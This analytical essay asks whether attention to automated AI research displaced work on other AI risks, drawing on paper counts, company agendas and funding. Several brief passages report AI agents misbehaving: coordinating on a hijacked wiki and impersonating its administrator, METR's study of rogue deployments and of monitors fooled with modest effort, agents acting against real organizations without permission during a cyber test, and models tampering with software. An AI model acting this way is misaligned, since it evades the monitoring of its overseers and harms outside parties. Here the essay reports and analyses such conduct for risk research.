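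In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want protections that work even if companies can't align every model or keep it from people who would misuse it. These could include better medical countermeasures against biological weapons, and repairs to the software that hospitals and power stations run on before attackers find the flaws.

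Misuse is a weak example of a neglected danger. Kulveit and colleagues count it, along with sudden takeover by a misaligned system, as one of the two scenarios that motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Biological weapons and hacking were prominent on the 2023 lists, before automated AI research had its own heading. The complaint is more convincing about defenses, because a company can carefully test whether its model helps to make a pathogen and still do nothing to help a city that has too few vaccines.

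### Many agents acting together

Thousands of agents can cause harm that tests of a single model would miss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as such a harm, involving many AI systems and no single defining event. In its account, small disruptions weaken society until one shock sets off a catastrophe. Because no single system is responsible, most risk management has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

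There have already been small incidents of agents working together in ways nobody intended. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In another, described by Moody (2026), OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. In May they began making some edits under a name that looked like the administrator's, with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

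Both incidents involved one company's agents, so research into automated AI research should help with problems like these. Companies that run thousands of research agents have good reason to study how they coordinate. The bigger gap is in research on how agents with different owners interact, such as those that trade against one another or run different parts of a supply chain. A company could learn little about these interactions even if it supervised its own research perfectly.

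### Harm that is already happening

Some harms come from AI that is already in use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. The problem was that hospitals relied on a tool that worked badly, not that it had superhuman ability, and better testing in real hospitals could have revealed its poor performance.

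Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, see a similar problem in American critical infrastructure, such as power and water. AI is becoming integral to running this infrastructure, and they argue that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Resilience's *AI and Ecocivilization* (2026) describes the danger as an extension of the disruption that large technology companies already cause.

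Workers can suffer before AI is able to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. An employer might stop training junior accountants because it expects AI to do their work, and the profession would shrink even if that forecast were wrong.

Better AI could reduce some of these harms. A more capable sepsis tool might miss fewer cases, so slowing AI down would not necessarily protect patients. Better models would help less with careless adoption, because organizations can also rely too heavily on a good tool.

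### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan object to the assumption that society will change as fast as AI capabilities do. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. In November they founded a nonprofit, STABL, to study these human and organizational limits.

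Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say many AI company leaders rate the potential highly but dismiss the obstacles because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. They add that some of the industry's strongest critics share this outlook and so focus on slowing capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) seems to fit this description, since it also treats self-improving AI as the decisive danger. People at the opposite end of the chart treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI's use.

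Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Skeptics reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle but want to work on speeding them up, for example by asking how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

They favor a broad range of defenses, including alignment, and call societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. That may already be out of date. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". However, the money may not have been spent yet, and the term is loose enough to cover very different projects.

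Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously enough to put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) first on their research agenda. In an experiment this summer, researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, without showing them the papers. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' work. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) writes that the agents could do the engineering but didn't change course when an approach had clearly failed, and takes this as a reason to doubt the whole premise of RSI. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is the more useful response because several stronger models have already come out.

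### From "AI will dominate" to preparing for a fast takeoff

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the writer Magnus Vinding criticizes an inference he sees among people who want to prevent bad outcomes from AI. They start from the premise that AI will dominate the future and quickly conclude that the best response is technical safety research for a fast takeoff, a sudden, rapid rise in AI capabilities. He argues that this conclusion needs several further assumptions.

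AI could take many decades, or even centuries, to become dominant. If it advanced quickly, the growth might still be spread across many systems, as in an economy, instead of concentrated in one. Even if one expects AI to dominate, the best way to influence the result might be to improve institutions, diplomatic relations and public values, or to save money and build a movement that can act later, when people know more.

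A defender could answer that fast, concentrated scenarios deserve priority even if they are unlikely, because the stakes are higher and influencing one system could influence everything. Vinding replies that a slow change could also fix a society's values permanently, and that people might have a better chance of improving the outcome in that case without accidentally causing harm. Influencing a single system may also require predicting which one will win, which is difficult when the leading companies are often only months apart.

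Part of Vinding's skepticism about speed is based on trends in computer hardware and economic growth. These trends are weaker evidence against an acceleration driven by better software, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such an acceleration may have begun. This doesn't affect his point about concentration, which doesn't depend on speed.

### Neglected, or pushed aside?

Most of these critics say only that their subject deserves more work, not that automated AI research took attention away from it.

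| Critic | Wants more attention for | Claim about the current focus |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual loss of human influence | Misuse and sudden takeover motivated most work on existential risk |
| *AI-enabled coups* | Seizure of power by a few people | Coups are much more neglected than AI takeover |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Institutions and resilience | Resilience is the most neglected defense |
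| Vinding | Slower and less concentrated change | Repeating one story may distort how people think |
| Moody | Issues behind the headlines | Talk of "rogue" AI obscures them |

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, before coding agents had taken over much of the companies' work. They contrasted their scenario with misuse and abrupt takeover, not with automated research. David Krueger, a co-author, later worked on Field and colleagues' interviews about automated AI research, so he evidently thinks both subjects deserve work.

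Vinding comes closest to saying that one subject displaced others. He suspects a "collective availability heuristic", in which people keep repeating one kind of AI story until it seems more likely, or more important, than it is. But he is describing how people think about fast takeoff in general, says his points probably don't contradict anyone's stated views, and offers no figures.

Moody objects more directly, but to the word "rogue", which treats software as if it had human motives. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it "a scandal" that a 1990s dream of a technological singularity still shapes the debate. Similar complaints predate coding agents. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warned that rival factions were presenting their own view of AI as the only one, and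 that lawmakers could therefore miss the real consequences.

These critics make claims about attention, and none of them shows that money or staff moved from one risk to another. Showing this would require data on funding, jobs and research.

### Does automated research lie upstream of the other risks?

The main reply to the critics is that faster AI research would make the other dangers all arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues list biological and cyber attacks, labor market disruption, and loss of control over AI systems. On this view, slowing or supervising automated research would allow more time to prepare for all of them. Suppose a danger is eight years away at the current pace and a defense takes six years to build. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger arrives in four years, two years before the defense is ready.

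The reply works well for coups, since the main scenarios depend on automated research. It also works for biological weapons, because vaccines take time to make and distribute. It is less clear whether it works for hacking. Chan and colleagues think attack and defense could speed up together in a largely digital field, but a small hospital may be slow to install a fix however quickly AI writes it.

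For jobs, the reply depends on whether Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions adapt slowly. If companies take years to reorganize around a new tool, doubling the speed of AI research will not double the speed of job losses. Chan and colleagues similarly accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress. These delays offer less protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organization to change.

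Even a successful limit on automated AI research might leave much of the problem in place, because the other risks could still arrive quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even without recursive self-improvement, and even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. This supports the worry that many dangers will arrive together.

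The reply fails for harms that don't depend on AI becoming more capable. Doubling the speed of research halves the time until a future danger, but the sepsis tool has already missed cases, and infrastructure operators already use AI that they can't adequately safeguard. A pause at the leading companies would give regulators more time to deal with these problems, but would not solve any of them.

Some ways of slowing research could make gradual disempowerment worse. The Institute for Progress's idea of moving chips from automated research to serving customers might make self-improvement safer but speed up the replacement of human workers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, most Americans would share in AI's benefits but have no paid work. Without the bargaining power that comes from being needed, they would depend on those who run the system to keep sharing those benefits.

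## Did work on other risks shrink as this focus grew?

Crowding out means that a focus on one risk takes attention, money or staff away from others. People who say this has happened may mean that work on other risks shrank, that it grew but its share of the total fell, or that it grew less than it should have.

Suppose that ten people study AI-designed pathogens and ten study automated research, and that two years later the numbers are twenty and eighty. Work on pathogens has doubled, but its share has dropped from a half to a fifth. Whether twenty people are enough depends on how dangerous the pathogens are, which headcounts don't measure. The growth in work on automated research took nothing from pathogen research if the seventy newcomers would otherwise have gone into banking.

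### Papers at the main conferences

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers by main subject. Safety papers were those about understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, and ethics papers were those about harm that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. On a sample, a second model from another developer agreed 98% of the time about which papers belonged to either field.

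| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9x |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8x |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1x |
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38x |

Ethics research nearly quadrupled, growing slightly faster than the conferences did, and the small part of it that deals with race kept pace. But safety research grew much faster, so ethics fell from 90% of the papers in the two fields combined in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

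Most of that safety research had little to do with automated AI research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of it. Silva used 19 categories of safety research, none of them for research automation. The closest, strategy and forecasting, has six papers in six years. Scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk and control (keeping a system safe even if it is misaligned) total 28 papers. Ethics therefore lost its share mainly to interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training.

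A subfield's share of safety papers can shrink even as its number of papers grows. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from about 19 to about 417.

Counts from these conferences leave out much of the work on automated research, because METR, Epoch AI and the AI companies often publish it on their own websites. The counts also stop in 2025. They can't show how fast work on automated research grew, but they are good evidence that research on discrimination and privacy did not collapse before 2026.

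The trend in safety research depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted many of the same papers using a broader definition that included making models robust. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg classed as safety and that also appear in the newer count, Silva's method classed only 27% as safety. The two methods mostly agreed about ethics, so the finding that ethics research grew is more reliable than any exact figure for safety.

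Roytburg also mapped who writes papers with whom, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that ethics papers discuss effects on working conditions and the environment much more than safety papers do, and that only safety papers used words for catastrophic risk. Researchers who rarely work together probably don't often switch fields, so the growth in safety is unlikely to have come mainly from ethicists changing subject. The fields could still compete for grants, jobs and press coverage.

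### Research at the companies

The best evidence that work on other risks fell in absolute terms comes from the AI companies' own research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Their interest in bias faded, and by the end of the period mostly academics were studying it.

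About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of academic papers. The gap was wider for misinformation, with 8 company papers and 53 academic ones. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them, but they searched only titles and abstracts for keywords and may have missed some.

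A subject can disappear from a company's papers while its staff still work on it. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. The study's data end a month after Anthropic launched Claude Code. The companies had turned away from research on bias before coding agents did much of the companies' work, so excitement about those agents can't explain the change.

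*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical reports and model documentation of seven American and Chinese developers from 2022 to 2025 for words connected with different risks. The developers covered discrimination and hate speech from the start, and gave more attention to hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the last two years. They rarely covered addiction to chatbots or deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI.

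This method treats a passing mention and a detailed test alike. A count of the pages that each system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) devotes to each risk would be more informative, but none appears to exist.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the leading technical conferences, where ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were on addiction and none were on deskilling. Research on these harms can't have fallen far, because there was hardly any to begin with.

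### What the research groups chose to study

METR's agenda moved towards automated research, from the 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to RE-Bench in 2024. By late 2025, METR had three main programs: assessing the risk that companies lose control of their AI, measuring capabilities, and finding out how well automated monitors catch bad behavior. The capabilities program covered automated research along with other autonomous abilities. METR told donors that each program could use about $5 million in 2026, so even the organization most closely associated with measuring automated research planned to spend at most about a third of that money on it.

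METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came out of the program on losing control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

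A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

Concern about models copying themselves has shifted to agents already working inside AI companies. But METR has focused on autonomous AI throughout, so its choices are weak evidence of whether work on biology, jobs or discrimination shrank.

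The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better test because it covers more risks. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, has six areas: hacking, dangerous uses of science, other crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence on people. On its list of research areas, AISI puts AI doing its own research under autonomy, next to self-copying and manipulation.

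AISI took an early interest in automated AI research and paid for Epoch AI's interviews with researchers about automation in 2024, but it didn't publish an introduction to the subject for governments and the public until November 30, 2026. In it, AISI warns that automated research could bring forward AI abilities useful for hacking and biological misuse, and presents this partly as a reason to keep working on those other risks.

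Blog titles from the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that hacking, not automated research, grew most in its public work. No title from 2025 contains "cyber", but ten from the first ten months of 2026 do. Two posts from 2026 have titles about biology, and one is about whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI also kept publishing studies on influence, including how people's phrasing affects a chatbot's flattery and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Titles are a crude measure, because AISI had already built more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability by May 2025.

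Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* start from the possibility of an intelligence explosion and examine other dangers.

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on the world. Of its 35 sets of questions, 12 are about the economy, 11 about AI systems in everyday use, six about threats and resilience, and six about AI-driven research. Only four of those last six are about AI research itself, including how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. The agenda also includes the question of how to keep people from losing their critical thinking as they defer to AI, one of the subjects that Chalkidis and Søgaard find missing elsewhere.

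A list of questions doesn't show how many people will work on each one. Axios also called the institute "a positioning play", since Anthropic's brand depends on looking responsible. The company nevertheless presented the automation of AI research as one subject among several while its own staff were automating a growing share of that work.

### Grants and staff

Spending would be better evidence than research agendas, but few organizations publish how they divide it. AISI announced in February 2026 that the first 60 projects had joined its Alignment Project, with £27 million in total from the institute and its partners. AISI also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on threats such as AI misuse and failures of critical systems (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). The Alignment Project has more than five times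 as much funding, but these are only two programs, and alignment research is not the same as research on automated AI development.

The largest sum went to a different risk, AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for these effects. Its priorities include how AI affects workers and how people can get through the changes. Anthropic has given no comparable figure for studying the dangers of automated research, so it is unclear which subject gets more of its money. But support for research on jobs did grow greatly in the same year that the focus on automated research was strongest.

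Staffing data are just as limited. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised jobs on a new team because, it said, models of how AI agents might cause harm, including by escaping human control, were "far less developed" than those for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons. In its reasons for hiring, AISI thus treated the risks closest to automated research as the neglected ones.

Nobody can say whether staff or money moved between risks across the field, because there appears to be no public record of staff or grants by risk for 2023 to 2026. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is the third in an annual series that maps the field's technical research, but each entry reflects only about two hours of work. Because it covers only technical safety, it also can't show whether people left research on elections or labor.

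### Hacking and biological weapons

Work on hacking, which was on the 2023 lists of risks along with biological weapons, clearly grew even as planning focused more on automated research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI companies, began with reports on safety frameworks in general. Its first report on applying them to a particular danger, published in February 2026, was about hacking (Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)).

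Every Forum member's framework already treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk, so they were an obvious subject for a joint report. Only half of the companies in METR's comparison covered automated research. The Forum's members had also set similar thresholds for hacking, most of which cover models that would let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that could carry out whole attacks on their own.

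AISI kept making its tests longer and more realistic. It built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to carry out many steps in sequence. One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

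Automated AI research and hacking rely on many of the same skills, because an agent that can find and fix a bug in training code can also look for a flaw in someone else's software. The AI Security Institute now has a joint team for risks that its 2025 agenda listed separately, according to its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. Better coding agents made automated research more plausible and hacking tests more urgent, so work on one did not have to grow at the other's expense.

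Biological risk is harder to test, because much of the danger depends on what people can do in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The models were from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. A trial like this takes far more effort than an automated benchmark, but it still received funding.

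Coding agents also gave biology researchers a new problem to study. Some developers of specialist biological AI tools, such as models that design molecules, publish only some details of how the tools work, sometimes to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tested whether agents could recreate such tools from limited information, using an evaluation the institute built with the organization SecureBio. If agents can, withholding the details gives less protection. The institute also studied whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models makes them safer. It found that the method worked, but that further training by someone else might undo the effect.

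This evidence doesn't show what share of effort went to biology or hacking, and a small, steady program could look busy to outsiders. But total work on hacking is very unlikely to have fallen, and there is no sign that work on biology did.

### Harm to the people who use chatbots

The case for neglect is strongest for research on harm to chatbot users. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, but they found only ten papers on its cognitive and mental-health effects at the leading technical conferences in 2025. Even if their keyword search missed nine out of ten such papers, the true count would be a hundred, well under 1% of the papers at those conferences.

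Technical conferences may be the wrong place to look for work on other risks, since psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reviewed empirical research on AI's risks to young people, including what researchers had proposed, built or tested to reduce them. AISI researchers studied how much chatbots can change people's political opinions. AISI also wrote in its first trends report that models were becoming more persuasive and that more people were using AI to look into political issues.

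Attention to other risks grew much faster outside research. Lawsuits accused Character.AI of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. Lawyers and state officials therefore gave these harms more attention while AI companies were debating how to slow automated research.

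Lawsuits can punish a company and force it to change a product, but they don't replace studies of which designs make people dependent. Work on user harm has grown too little by almost any standard that accounts for the number of users.

Silva found only 28 conference papers in six years on control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk, although companies and governments treat several of these as among the most serious dangers. If ten papers a year on mental health are too few, then the subjects that supposedly crowded out that work have too few as well.

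### Other explanations for neglect

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get so little research, and automated AI research isn't one of them:

- Companies first deal with the harms that regulators can fine them for, such as discrimination.
- They prefer work that makes their products more attractive, and advice to use a chatbot less does the opposite.
- Some harms are easier to see. A violent image is plain to anyone, while dependence may build up over months of ordinary conversations.
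- Researchers choose problems on which they can make quick progress, because both academics and companies reward it.
- Academics follow the companies, which have the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

They call the list incomplete and say it rests heavily on their own perception, so its items are hypotheses. The hypothesis about ease of measurement fits the cases here particularly well. A program can tell whether an agent broke into a simulated network, which helps explain why tests of hacking multiplied. To measure addiction, researchers need to follow people over time and see records of their conversations, which the companies hold.

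Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives, along with outsiders' lack of access to data. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or help someone sue it. They therefore propose that companies give approved researchers privacy-protected records of how their systems behave in use, with legal protection for those who share the data in good faith.

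Part of their explanation is closer to the critics' view. They argue that ideas about existential risk led companies to see the model itself as the source of danger and to pay less attention to how people use it. If so, concern about future catastrophe did displace work on present harm, but before coding agents became important. Their evidence is a change in what companies published, and they can't separate the effect of these ideas from commercial pressure, since both would push companies towards alignment and testing.

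Public events also shifted attention, since an accident can redirect a research team within weeks, whatever its agenda. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI's agents acted against real people and organizations without permission. In the following weeks the institute published work on securing its tests, on why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to tamper with software that others would install, and on how often GPT-6 Astra did the same in simulations. The break-in at Hugging Face had a similar effect at OpenAI, which paused some of its training.

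The best evidence that the focus on automated research did not cause the older gaps is that they appeared while automated research was still a specialist subject. Companies had lost interest in bias by March 2025, and there was almost no research on addiction in 2025 or the years before. The focus could still have made these gaps worse in 2026, for example by taking up the time of senior researchers and officials, which counts of papers or grants would not show. Silva has collected conference papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published theirs.
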